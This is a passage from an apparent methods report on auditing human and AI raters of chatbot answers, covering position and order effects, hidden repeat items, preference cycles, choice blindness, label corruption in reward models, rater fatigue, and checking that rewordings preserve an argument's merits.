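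In a swap test, the order term *b* can be estimated directly from the flips. If a rater's two verdicts on a pair are independent, the odds of choosing the first slot twice rather than the second slot twice are *e*<sup>2*b*</sup>, because the scores of the two answers cancel. In our audit these odds are 48 to 24, so *e*<sup>2*b*</sup> = 2 and *b* is about 0.35. Being first therefore multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.41, but the effect on its probability of winning depends on how closely matched the two answers are.

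| Chance A wins with no position effect | A in first slot | A in second slot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.6% | 41.4% | 17 points |
| 75% | 80.9% | 68.0% | 13 points |
| 90% | 92.7% | 86.4% | 6 points |
| 99% | 99.3% | 98.6% | under 1 point |

If all 400 pairs were like the third row, we would expect about 50 flips toward the first slot and 25 toward the second, close to the 48 and 24 in the audit. So the average shift of 6 points is compatible with a shift of 17 points on evenly matched answers, the comparisons for which laboratories most need raters. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI judges, whose verdicts became more consistent as the gap in quality between the two answers widened. A laboratory that finds a 3-point excess for the first slot across a mix of easy and hard pairs can therefore learn little from it until it knows how many pairs were close.

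The model can estimate *b* only if the display order varies in the right way. Suppose a laboratory always shows its new models' answers first and compares them only with older models' answers. If the new models win, either their quality or their slot could be responsible. Showing even one pair in both orders solves the problem, as does a loop of three comparisons. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same margin, with each winner in the first slot, the scores cancel around the loop and only the order term remains. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this, so a laboratory can check its design before fitting the model. The inference still depends on the model, particularly its assumption that the slot has the same effect for every pair.

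Averaging the two orders is a common alternative, but it doesn't quite remove the effect of *b*. For the 90% pair above, the average of the two chances is 89.6%, which is close to the true figure. A judge with *b* = 2, who would give the first slot 88% of evenly matched contests, would choose the better answer of that pair 98.5% of the time when it came first and 54.9% when it came second, an average of 76.7%. The better answer still wins, but by a much smaller margin than the difference in quality warrants. When Cai and colleagues took verdicts from five order-sensitive AI judges and kept nearly all the pairs in one order, a model that pooled the verdicts and ignored order predicted human preferences markedly worse, while models with an order term stayed stable. They gave no order term to the human comparisons in their data, which assumes that people have no position bias or that chance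 had balanced it out.

The same approach works for sequence effects. Li and Ding model the log-odds that an AI judge accepts an item as a function of the item's quality, whether the judge accepted the previous item, whether the item opens the session, and how strict the judge is in that session. They had three AI judges each rate the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. An auditor could fit the same model to people's verdicts, provided the raters saw the items in different orders.

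### How much order sways people

Mathur and colleagues looked for the same dependence in human raters, using existing datasets of labels and scores from online workers. In two tasks with yes-or-no labels, a worker's previous answer helped to predict the current one even after controlling for the expert answer. Among workers who used both labels, having just answered "true" lowered the odds of answering "true" again by about 17% when they judged whether one sentence follows from another, and by about 40% when they judged which of two events came first. In ratings of the emotions in news headlines, the effect disappeared once the researchers filtered out low-quality workers. They suggest that the six other ratings between two ratings of the same emotion may have diluted it.

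Mathur and colleagues' largest dataset consists of scores from 0 to 100 for machine translations, in batches of 100 sentences with at least 15 workers per batch. Here the effect went the other way, and a score tended to resemble the one before it. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced this gap only to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the sentences in the same order. Averaging would have reduced independent noise to about a quarter. The dependence was strongest in the first third of a batch and, among reliable workers, fell by about two-thirds by the last third, so starting with a few practice items and discarding their scores would probably help. Mathur and colleagues also point out that someone who controls the order could raise a system's score by always showing its output after a good translation.

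To study how verdicts drift over a session, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*) had 908 Americans label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The researchers randomly divided the tweets into batches of 50 and randomised the order within each batch, but all 15 raters of a batch saw the same order. The fiftieth tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. Fatigue or boredom would explain this, but Beck and colleagues can't rule out other causes or a flaw in the randomisation.

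The evidence is somewhat weaker than the significance tests suggest. The standard errors are about what one would get by treating all 44,550 labels as independent, but each tweet received 15 labels, all at the same position in its batch. If slightly milder tweets happened to fall late in the batches, all 15 raters would have seen them late. Giving each rater a separate order would have avoided this problem without requiring more labels.

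The order of questions matters as well as the order of items. The tweet data come from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which randomly assigned raters to one of five task layouts. Raters who labelled all their tweets for hate speech and then all of them for offensive language called 54.4% offensive, compared with 59.0% for raters who did the two rounds in the opposite order. When raters answered both questions about one tweet before moving to the next, asking about hate speech first raised the share of hate speech labels from 28.2% to 29.6%, while the share of offensive labels barely changed (58.5% and 58.8%). Putting both questions on one screen gave the fewest labels of either kind. Because the assignment was random, the larger differences are hard to explain except by the layout.

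Kern and colleagues then trained classifiers on the labels from each layout. The classifier trained on labels from raters who answered the hate speech question second for each tweet was the worst at detecting hate speech, with a balanced accuracy of 68.1%, against 70.4% when raters answered it first. They also report low agreement between layouts on which tweets count as hate speech. This is harder to interpret because a different set of three raters labelled each tweet in each layout and no layout ran twice, so some of the disagreement is what any two sets of three people would show. Randomising the order of tweets does not address any of this unless the laboratory also varies the order of the questions.

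Much less is known about position bias in people who compare chatbot answers, and several of the available figures are easy to misread. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Leaving ties aside, raters preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of verdicts on every criterion except safety. That would be a large position bias if the answers were randomly assigned to A and B, but if particular models tended to supply A, it may only mean that those models were better. *PerSo* (2026), a study of how well AI systems understand persuasion, warns against reading its human participants' choices as position bias, because the correct option came second in most of the items they saw.

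*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) covers 27,734 comparisons with randomised positions. People preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time. Three AI judges leaned toward it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. The figure for people is informative about position bias only if they saw the answers in the randomised positions. If the researchers shuffled the answers after people had voted, the shuffling alone would produce a share of about 50%. Even if people did see the randomised positions, an even split could result from some raters favouring the first answer and others the second.

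Other 2026 evidence suggests that people have a mild position bias. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered multiple-choice questions with options in random order and chose the first option in only 20.9% of 1,618 answers, when 25% would be neutral. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. On a science test in which the correct answer always came first, they chose it 38.2% of the time, but that figure reflects their knowledge as well as any position bias. Kirk and colleagues repeated their four-panel experiment with an AI model simulating each participant, and found that the simulated users had stronger position biases than the people.

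None of these studies showed people the same pair of chatbot answers in both positions, and a limited search found no published study that did. The best current guess is that people have less position bias than many AI judges, but a laboratory cannot assume that this holds for its own interface, instructions and raters.

### What shuffling leaves in place

Giving each rater a separate random order makes comparisons between items fair, but it doesn't correct an overall change in how often raters apply a label. If Beck and colleagues had done this, each tweet would on average have appeared in the middle of a batch. Its chance of being labelled hate speech would then have been about 1.4 percentage points lower than in first place, and its chance of being labelled offensive about 2.2 points lower. The dataset would still have contained fewer of both labels than one made from shorter sessions.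 This matters if a developer uses the share of outputs rated harmful to decide whether a system is safe enough to release.

Averages can also mislead a laboratory that compares groups of answers. Li and Ding simulated two groups of items with the same average quality on the log-odds scale, one much more varied than the other. When they shuffled the items and compared average acceptance rates, the varied group appeared better in 83.1% of runs with 30 sessions and 98.1% with 150, so the error became more common with more data. The cause is the curve that turns quality into a chance of acceptance. Two items at −0.5 on the log-odds scale each have a 38% chance, while items at −2 and +1, with the same average quality, have chances of 12% and 73%, which average 42.5%. This would happen even without order effects, and it doesn't mislead a laboratory that only wants to know what share of answers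 raters accept.

For most other averages, shuffling works as its advocates claim, even when the judges are badly biased. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines whether AI systems favour text by their own model when choosing between two texts. In the median run, position alone decided 40% of the items. Yet the average advantage of a system's own text was −0.026 over all trials and −0.025 over the items that the system decided the same way in both orders. A selector that always takes the first text scores exactly one half in such a test, so neither its habit nor anything else about its choices can be seen in the average.

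Randomising order reduces its effect on single items but does not remove it. A rough estimate from Mathur and colleagues' figures is that when 15 workers share one order, the previous sentence typically moves a translation's average score by about 0.05 standard deviations. Separate orders would cut this to about 0.02. The remaining error is random and grows as the number of raters falls. With few raters, counterbalancing also has an advantage over coin tosses. If 15 raters judge an evenly matched pair and chance puts answer A first for 11 of them, the order term from the swap test gives A an expected 54% of their verdicts, compared with 50.6% under a planned split of eight and seven. With only 15 raters, ordinary sampling error is larger than either effect.

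Even in a random order, an individual rater can get several similar items in a row by chance, and this may affect how they score the next one. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, showed texts in random order to people who scored how subjective each one was. One rater said afterwards that several subjective texts in a row may have made them look for signs of objectivity and rate the next text as more objective. This is one person's recollection, but it describes a familiar contrast effect, and randomising the order doesn't remove the affected scores from the data.

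These errors matter more when a laboratory acts on individual verdicts. Xu and colleagues found that changing the order of the options on the grading scale changed which answer an AI judge ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts, even where average agreement with human ratings hardly moved. For people, the swap test above implies that at least 6% of verdicts would have gone the other way if the answers had changed places, and about 17% on evenly matched pairs. Randomising positions ensures that these errors favour neither answer on average, but preference datasets often hold only one verdict per pair, so nobody can tell which verdicts are wrong.

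## Asking the same rater again, later or in a different state

Asking the same rater the same question twice is the most direct way to learn how much a verdict depends on the occasion. The main difficulty is carryover. The rater may remember her first verdict, want to stand by it, or have learned something in between.

### Building hidden repeats

A hidden repeat is an item that the software puts back into a rater's queue, unmarked, among new items. The laboratory then compares her two verdicts on it.

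Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used hidden repeats while studying a habit of AI-assisted prose, the overuse of "rather than" in research papers on language technology. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 passages as annoying, legitimate, unsure or garbled, without knowing where each came from, in two batches on different days. In each batch, each annotator saw 40 early passages again later, under new identifiers and mixed with the remaining items. The researchers excluded the repeats when they calculated how often passages were labelled annoying.

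One annotator gave the same label both times on 76% of the 80 repeats (about 61), and the other on 84% (about 67). Each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the difference between the annotators could be chance. They agreed with each other on 73.6% of passages, so the less consistent annotator matched their own earlier labels only slightly more often than they matched the other annotator's.

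Percentages like these overstate raters' consistency when one label dominates. Someone who calls a random 10% of passages annoying each time, and the rest legitimate, will repeat their own label 82% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by its maximum possible value. The two annotators' 73.6% agreement becomes a kappa of only 0.18, which implies that chance would have produced about 68%. Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore looked at the label "annoying" separately. Few passages moved into or out of it on repeat, and each annotator agreed with their own earlier use of the label far more than with the other annotator's. The researchers conclude that the two annotators have partly different tastes.

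A laboratory can describe the pool with a few repeats from each of many raters, but it needs many more from each rater to judge individuals. Ghafouri and colleagues define a rater's temporal consistency as the share of repeated items on which she gives the same verdict, and suggest that a value near one half on two-way choices probably means she has no preference. Ten repeats are too few to apply this to one person. A rater who chooses at random between two options will match her earlier verdict on seven or more of ten items about 17% of the time. In a later set, one of Zamaraeva's annotators kept all ten labels on ten hidden repeats, but a person who changes one label in five would do that about one time in nine. With 40 repeats, a cutoff of 27 matches misclassifies about 2% of raters who choose at random and about 2% of those who keep 80% of their verdicts.

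A rater who gives everything the same score passes every repeat test, so an audit also needs items that should change the verdict. In the machine-translation data that Mathur and colleagues analysed, each batch of 100 included ten exact repeats and ten deliberately damaged copies, which should score lower than the originals. A laboratory comparing answers about refrigerators could do the same by pairing an answer with a copy that leaves out the cost calculation.

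The repeat should come late enough that raters have forgotten their first verdict, but before they have really changed their minds. Nobody knows in advance how quickly raters forget, so the laboratory can randomly assign repeats to intervals of, say, an hour, a day and a week. If memory is keeping the flip rate down, the rate should rise with the interval and then level off. If it keeps rising and the flips mostly go in one direction, raters' standards are probably changing.

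New identifiers hide a repeat from a rater who looks at item numbers, but not from one who remembers the text. It helps to surround the refrigerator question with other questions about appliances and to keep any earlier verdict off the screen. The laboratory should still choose repeats at random, because a baseline flip rate measured only on forgettable items may not apply to memorable ones. To avoid deceiving raters, it can tell them when they sign up that some items may recur, without saying which. Zamaraeva's two annotators were co-authors and presumably knew that repeats were coming.

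### How the first verdict affects the second

Memory lowers the observed flip rate. If a rater would flip on 18% of repeats but copies her first verdict from memory a third of the time, the laboratory will observe flips on 12%. When the laboratory compares a changed form with an unchanged repeat, and raters copy from memory equally often in both arms, the only effect is to make any real difference look a third smaller.

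Raters may remember their earlier verdicts less often when the text has changed, which can distort the comparison between identical and reworded repeats. Suppose a laboratory rewords an answer, the new wording has no effect, and raters flip 18% of their verdicts when they judge afresh. If they copy half their earlier verdicts when the text is identical but only a quarter when it is reworded, they will flip 9% of the unchanged repeats and 13.5% of the reworded ones. The laboratory would then measure a 4.5-point effect that doesn't exist. When the answers swap positions, a rater who remembers the content of the answer she chose will choose it again, but one who remembers only that she clicked on the left will click there again and flip her verdict.

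Raters who want to look consistent also flip less often, especially if they suspect that the laboratory is checking them. A first choice can also change what raters actually prefer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, a study of whether raters notice when someone reverses their choices, recounts earlier experiments in which psychologists led people to believe they had picked a face they had rejected. The false belief carried over into their later choices. Asking raters to justify their first verdict in writing may therefore strengthen carryover, so it seems wise not to do this for items that will be repeated.

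Learning usually shifts a rater's verdicts in one direction. Zamaraeva and colleagues warn that reading many examples, forming ideas about them and getting tired can all make an annotator more sensitive. One of their two annotators reported this, and found 11.5% of uses in recent papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a set labelled later. The other annotator's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%, so practice doesn't affect everyone the same way, though the two sets contained different passages. Zamaraeva and colleagues also kept some older, inoffensive papers in their second batch because earlier research had found that how readily people apply a category depends on how common it is. A second round should therefore have the same mix of items as the first.

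The randomised comparison with unchanged repeats protects against all three, but repeating only the original form isn't quite enough. In the table, a rater picks answer A 90% of the time in form 1 and 80% of the time in form 2, and her two verdicts are independent.

| First showing | Second showing | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Form 1 | Form 1 | 18% |
| Form 2 | Form 2 | 32% |
| Form 1 | Form 2 | 26% |
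| Form 2 | Form 1 | 26% |

The rater's flip rate is 8 points higher when the form changes than when form 1 is repeated. But form 2 makes the item a closer call, so she flips more on it even when nothing changes. The two unchanged arms average 25%, and changing the form adds only 1 point to that. In general this excess equals (*p* − *q*)², where *p* and *q* are her chances of picking A in the two forms, and here that is 0.1². Because a 10-point shift barely changes the total number of flips, the auditor has to detect it by checking whether more flips go one way than the other.

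The excess over both baselines is more useful than the directional shift when raters move in opposite directions. If a rewording raises the chance of choosing A by 30 percentage points for half the raters and lowers it by 30 for the rest, the directional shift is zero but the excess is 0.3², or 9 percentage points. An audit with all four arms can detect both changes that go in one direction and changes that cancel out.

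If a laboratory saves money by repeating every pair only in reversed order, both the occasion and the position change, so the repeats don't measure consistency alone. An auditor can still use them to estimate how far the average verdict leans toward one slot, as in the swap test, but cannot tell what share of the flips would have happened if the order had stayed the same.

The alternative is to give each form to different raters, so that nobody has a first verdict to remember, defend or learn from. The assignment has to be random within the same pool and the same days, because otherwise a difference between two vendors' staff could be mistaken for an effect of the form. As with a swap test that splits the pool, the laboratory can then measure only the shift in A's share, not individual flips.

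A laboratory can detect an individual rater's bias without showing her any item twice. The software randomly assigns half of her items to form 1 and half to form 2. For example, if answer positions are random and she picks the left answer in 140 of 200 different pairs, she almost certainly favours the left.

Randomising which form each rater sees first also lets the laboratory check a repeat design for memory effects. The first verdicts on each form come from different raters, so comparing them is free of carryover. If the shift between forms is clearly larger among first verdicts than among second ones, that suggests memory is diluting the effect.

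### Looking for cycles

A laboratory can test a rater's consistency without repeating any pair by checking whether her preferences are transitive. If she prefers answer A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C. All three verdicts need to come from the same person, because a group's votes can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are transitive.

The expected number of cycles is related to the baseline flip rate. Suppose a rater truly ranks A above B above C and errs on each pair independently with probability *e*. She produces a cycle in two ways:

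- she errs only on A against C, with probability *e*(1 − *e*)²;
- she errs on both of the other pairs and gets A against C right, with probability *e*²(1 − *e*).

If a rater has a consistent ranking but errs independently with probability *e* on each comparison, the chance of a cycle in a triple (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse) is *e*(1 − *e*), half the flip rate for unchanged repeats. A rater who errs 10% of the time flips on 18% of repeated pairs and gives cycles in 9% of triples.

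Real triples usually produce fewer cycles, because A and C differ more in quality than A and B or B and C, and so are easier to tell apart. If the error rate is 20% on each of the two close pairs and 5% on the wide one, cycles appear in 7% of triples, but an average of 24.5% of verdicts flip on a repeat. A low cycle rate is therefore weak evidence that verdicts would survive a repeat. Even a rater who clicks at random produces cycles in only a quarter of triples.

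Layout also affects how often a rater's choices form a cycle. If the software shows A to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A, a rater who always clicks on the left produces a cycle every time. With random positions, she would do so in a quarter of triples. Deliberately using both layouts can help separate position bias from noise.

A cycle also isn't always a sign of a careless rater. Suppose a rater compares three answers about the refrigerator on cost, waste and effort. She ranks them A, B, C on cost, B, C, A on waste, and C, A, B on effort. If she always picks the answer that is better on two of the three, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and she will give the same verdicts next week. Giving her less weight as a noisy rater would be a mistake, but the cycle still matters because a reward model that assigns each answer a single score can't represent her preferences.

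### Accidental repeats in PRISM

Existing datasets sometimes contain unplanned repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where one rater had scored nearly the same content more than once. They report 683 such pairs, with scores differing by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale in 136 of them (19.9%).

That figure is not the rate at which people change their minds about identical content, because only 44 of the 136 cases had the same prompt, answer and model. Those 44 had an average gap of 35 points. In the other 92, something besides the occasion may have differed. The 44 cases don't give a rate either, because Ghafouri and colleagues kept only pairs at least 15 points apart. As they acknowledge, this means nobody can say how many exact repeats received similar scores. They classify 57% of the 44 as non-attitudes, but that is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of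 all verdicts.

The larger figures in the same paper are harder to interpret. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold found 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, 55% of them inconsistent. The most likely explanation is that this larger pool matches only the prompts. PRISM participants scored several models' answers to the same opening message, and scoring different answers differently is not inconsistent. The paper also gives an average gap of 23.7 points across all candidate pairs. If four-fifths of those pairs were less than 15 points apart, the remaining fifth would have to average almost 60 points, far more than the 35 found among the exact repeats. The average probably comes from the larger pool.

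The 15-point threshold is also fairly easy to exceed. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the changes in a rater's scores, and if those changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, about a third of them will be larger. They nevertheless describe anything beyond the threshold as more than ordinary noise. A planned audit would do better to record every difference, including zeros, and the time between the two scores.

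### Raters who defend a choice they didn't make

Wu's experiment on choice blindness seems at first to show a worse problem than raters changing their verdicts. The psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues discovered the effect in 2005 by asking people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly handing them the one they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps, and otherwise explained in detail why they had chosen the face they had rejected.

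Wu applied the method to judgments of AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each saw 20 pairs of short answers from a public dataset of human preferences, side by side in random positions, and picked the better answer in each pair. In ten of the 20 trials, the next page showed a single answer under a heading identifying it as their choice and asked them to justify it. In four of those ten, it was the answer they had rejected. The page had no A or B label and no copy of the other answer, so participants could catch the swap only by remembering what they had read.

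Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When the rejected answer was swapped in, the participant praised it as specific and accurate, though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

People's written justifications suggest that many of them had not simply accepted the substitute. AI models sorted the 200 justifications by source, and Wu reports checking all the labels by hand.

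| What the justification drew on | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the substituted answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to trace to either | 71 | 35.5% |

Participants demonstrably adopted the reasons for the other answer in only 42 cases. In 69 they kept describing their original choice, apparently without noticing the mismatch or without bothering to mention it. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine participants described the swapping although they had never objected to it during the task. It is easy to stay silent on a paid task, so the 91% is better read as the share of swaps that nobody reported than as the share that nobody noticed.

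Wu argues that this matters for training because people who don't object leave the same corrupted data whether or not they noticed. But an ordinary pipeline stores the participant's click, which came before the swap and was correct. The data would be wrong only if something else reversed the label afterwards. That can happen, as with a scoring bug Wu describes in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The bug picked the wrong winner in nearly half the examples, and somebody found it by hand months after release. The experiment is good evidence that asking raters to confirm or explain their choices would not catch such an error.

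Wu's study contains no evidence about how often raters change their verdicts. Wu never showed anyone the same pair twice for a fresh verdict, and lists test-retest stability among the questions for future work. A rater who failed to notice the swap might still choose the original answer every time, while one who remembered the text well might object to every swap and yet change her verdict a week later. An auditor who wants to test stability therefore needs to have the rater choose between both answers again, since a rater who goes along with "you chose this one" has not made a new judgment.

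Wu then tested how much wrong labels harm reward models, using the same public dataset, with 160,800 training comparisons. In separate runs, Wu reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell only slightly at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, shrank much faster. It halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

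Part of that halving is arithmetic, because reversing labels at random always pulls them toward an even split. If 90% of raters prefer an answer and 16.3% of labels are then reversed, about 77% of the labels still favour it, and the log-odds that a reward model is trained to fit fall from 2.2 to 1.2. But corruption also made the reward models worse at choosing answers. Wu used each model to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers, then graded the picks with the model trained on untouched labels. The benefit of picking this way shrank as corruption grew and disappeared at 50%, even though every corrupted model gave its picks rising scores.

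Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the labels on the clearest pairs were reversed instead. An honest rater is also most likely to change their verdict on close pairs.

By the baseline formula, a harmful error rate of 16.3% would produce a flip rate of about 27% on repeated items. The comparison is rough, because Wu added errors to a dataset that already contained some, and because both models were much smaller than those developers normally use for this purpose. Still, hidden repeats let a laboratory estimate the noise before it trains anything, whereas Wu's own methods for detecting corrupted labels require either several trained models or a reference model known to be clean.

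### Comparing a rater with herself in another state

Most repeat tests are designed as if the rater's state were the same each time. But she may be tired, rushed or upset when she returns, and Beck and colleagues' finding that raters apply labels less often late in a session may reflect fatigue. To learn whether a rater's state changes her verdicts, the laboratory has to vary it separately from the items, the raters and the date.

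To test whether a rater's state affects her verdicts, the laboratory can ask each rater for several times that suit her and randomly choose among them, then randomise where in the session each item falls. If raters choose their own hours, those who work at midnight may differ from those who work at ten in the morning, and they may get different items. The laboratory should also spread end-of-day sessions over many dates. If every late session took place on the same Friday, the effect of new instructions issued that morning would look like fatigue.

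The laboratory can then use hidden repeats to compare the two states. Each rater sees some items at the start of two sessions, some at the end of two sessions, and some at the start of one and the end of the other. The number of days between sessions is the same for all items, and the mixed items appear equally often in each order. The arithmetic is the same as for two forms. If a fresh rater picks A 90% of the time and a tired one 80%, the verdict flips 18% of the time between two starts, 32% between two ends and 26% between a start and an end. The rise from 18% to 32% shows that raters are less decisive on these items when tired. The direction of the flips on the mixed items shows what fatigue makes raters choose, provided that the laboratory classifies the answers by a feature it named beforehand, such as which is shorter or more comforting.

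A short questionnaire before, during and after the session can record how tired and how stressed the rater feels, for example on a scale of one to five. Answering should be optional, and the answers should not affect her pay or reach her supervisor, or she will have a reason to hide tiredness or stress. The answers are useful for checking whether the end of a session is more tiring, but they can't replace the random assignment. A difficult batch might both tire a rater and change her verdicts, so tiredness and changed verdicts would be correlated even if tiredness had no effect on them.

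The laboratory can test how a rater's state affects verdicts without making anyone's work worse. It can use the variation that ordinary shifts already contain, or intervene in ways that reduce strain, such as giving a random half of the raters an extra break before the last block of items. The break also helps to separate fatigue from learning. If labelling returns to its early level afterwards, fatigue is the better explanation, because the effects of practice should persist. Where raters must handle distressing material anyway, the laboratory could randomise whether their preference judgments come before or after it, leaving the total exposure unchanged. Even this should have an ethics review and an easy way for raters to stop.

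Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the most developed account of why a rater's state could matter for training, though it remains a hypothesis. They suggest that people under sustained strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge emotion at once, validate the user without conditions and put off practical advice. The strain might carry over from other work or arise during rating, when the prompts concern abuse or self-harm. If it arises during rating, verdicts should drift within a session as the share of such prompts rises.

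In the simplest model, a fraction *f* of verdicts come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the more comforting answer by δ. The recorded share choosing that answer then rises by *f*δ. If strain affects a fifth of verdicts and δ is 15 percentage points, the share rises by 3 points, however many raters there are. Shared conditions also reduce the number of independent verdicts. In groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 between members, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among people who rate AI answers.

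They derive five predictions from this account, and only the first is about raters' verdicts.

| Prediction | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Preference for unconditional validation grows with a rater's cumulative exposure to distressing content | Individual raters' records, which developers keep private |
| Models show the comforting style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral ones | Model outputs |
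| Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on prompts about trauma | Outputs, and knowledge of the raters' conditions |
| On prompts about distress, affected models validate the user much more than they steer toward help | Outputs, and knowledge of the raters' conditions |
| On borderline safety prompts, affected models offer support where others give a stock refusal | Outputs, and knowledge of the raters' conditions |

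They also set numerical thresholds for a pilot. Automatic classifications of the models' sentences must reach a kappa above 0.6 against independent reference labels, and continuous measures must reach an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement between scores) above 0.7. Repeated samples from the same model should correlate above 0.7. Models must then differ by more than 0.3 standard deviations in how much more comforting they are on distressing prompts than on neutral ones, and the difference must be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

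These standards all apply to an instrument that measures how models write, and none of them defines how large a shift in raters' verdicts would be worth worrying about. The planned pilot compares three training stages of one small open model, Tülu 3 8B. An AI model, GPT-4o, supplied the ratings for the preference-training stage. A positive result would show that the instrument can detect differences in emotional style, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that it could not establish that human raters' states caused them.

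Their proposals for existing preference data are more useful to an auditor. Where nobody recorded raters' states, timestamps give session lengths and the gaps between verdicts, and the prompts show how much distressing material a rater has just seen. An auditor can check whether verdicts drift with these measures and whether many raters' verdicts change suddenly at once. The hypothesis becomes less likely if verdicts stay stable after controlling for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, or if no drift appears within the sessions of raters who can be followed individually. It becomes more likely if drift remains after those controls and varies with exposure to distressing material, but only a comparison that randomises exposure or relief could show that the rater's state was the cause.

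## Rewording an argument without changing its merits

Rewording changes the text of an answer, whereas swapping two answers or asking again a week later does not. Before the laboratory can treat a changed verdict as a flip, it has to show that the paraphrase is an equivalent rewording, one that keeps the claims, evidence and reasoning and so leaves the argument's merits the same. Most of the work in testing rewording goes into showing this equivalence.

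### Listing what must not change

Suppose answer A in the refrigerator item reads: "Your refrigerator probably only needs a new door seal, which costs about $60. A new refrigerator would cost about $900 and save you about $40 a year in electricity, so you would need 21 years to recover the extra money. I would repair it."

The auditor starts by listing everything in the argument that a careful reader could weigh:

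1. The refrigerator probably needs only a new door seal.
2. A new seal costs about $60.
3. A new refrigerator costs about $900.
4. It would save about $40 a year in electricity.
5. It would therefore take 21 years to recover the extra $840.
6. The adviser would repair the old one.

The list keeps the hedges, because "probably" and "about" limit what the argument claims. It also shows what the argument leaves out. For example, the answer gives no source for its prices, so a rewording that attributes them to the manufacturer adds evidence.

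Next, the laboratory has several people or models write rewordings. Here are two that a writer might produce.

| Rewording | Text |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | I would repair it. The problem is probably just the door seal, and a new one costs about $60. If you spend about $900 on a new refrigerator instead, you will save about $40 a year in electricity, and it will take you 21 years to get back the extra money. |
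| Unacceptable | Repair it. All your refrigerator needs is a $60 door seal. A new one would cost $900 and save you a mere $40 a year, so you would never get your money back. |

The acceptable version moves the conclusion to the front and changes the sentence structure, but keeps all six entries and their hedges. The unacceptable version turns a probable diagnosis into a certain one and rough prices into exact ones, though many readers would say it makes the same argument. It also changes 21 years to "never", which follows only if the new refrigerator would break down before then, a claim that isn't in the original. The word "mere" is harder to classify, since it adds no fact but implies that $40 is a small amount. If raters chose A more often after reading this version, nobody could tell whether they liked its style or thought it made a stronger case.

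### Who writes the rewordings and who checks them

People who will not give verdicts on the item should check each rewording against the list, because a rater who has compared two versions line by line will recognise them in her queue. For each entry, the checker marks whether the rewording keeps, drops, weakens or strengthens it, and then notes anything the rewording adds. The laboratory discards rewordings that fail. It must not use the verdicts to decide which rewordings are equivalent, because if it discards every version that changes verdicts, it will never find an effect.

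Checking entry by entry is safer than asking whether two texts mean the same, because people differ in how closely two texts must match to count as the same. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) includes profiles, written by a language model, of individual annotators who judged whether pairs of questions were paraphrases. One profile describes an annotator who gives high scores when two questions share a topic, object and intent, even if a condition differs slightly. Another describes an annotator who doesn't accept overlap in meaning as sufficient. In an argument, a small difference in a condition can change the advice, as it does between "repair it if the motor is sound" and "repair it".

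Language models can reword arguments cheaply, but they tend to change the text in particular ways. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) used 57 measures to examine how models rewrite arguments to improve them. The models shortened the texts, merged sentences, used longer words and made the arguments more persuasive and coherent. Instructing a model to reword without improving might reduce these changes, but the laboratory would have to check.

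Models can also change the conclusion. In one experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money buys happiness. An AI judge classified the essays' positions, and the share that were neutral was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a model than among those who had no model. Some of the difference may come from the writers, if they decided for themselves how much to rely on the model. In a separate test, essays that models had edited moved toward supporting self-driving cars. Different models produced similar shifts, so five rewordings from five models may be less varied than they look. A model's habits affect all of its rewordings, so it is better to have people write some of them, and to compare the rewordings with one another as well as with the original.

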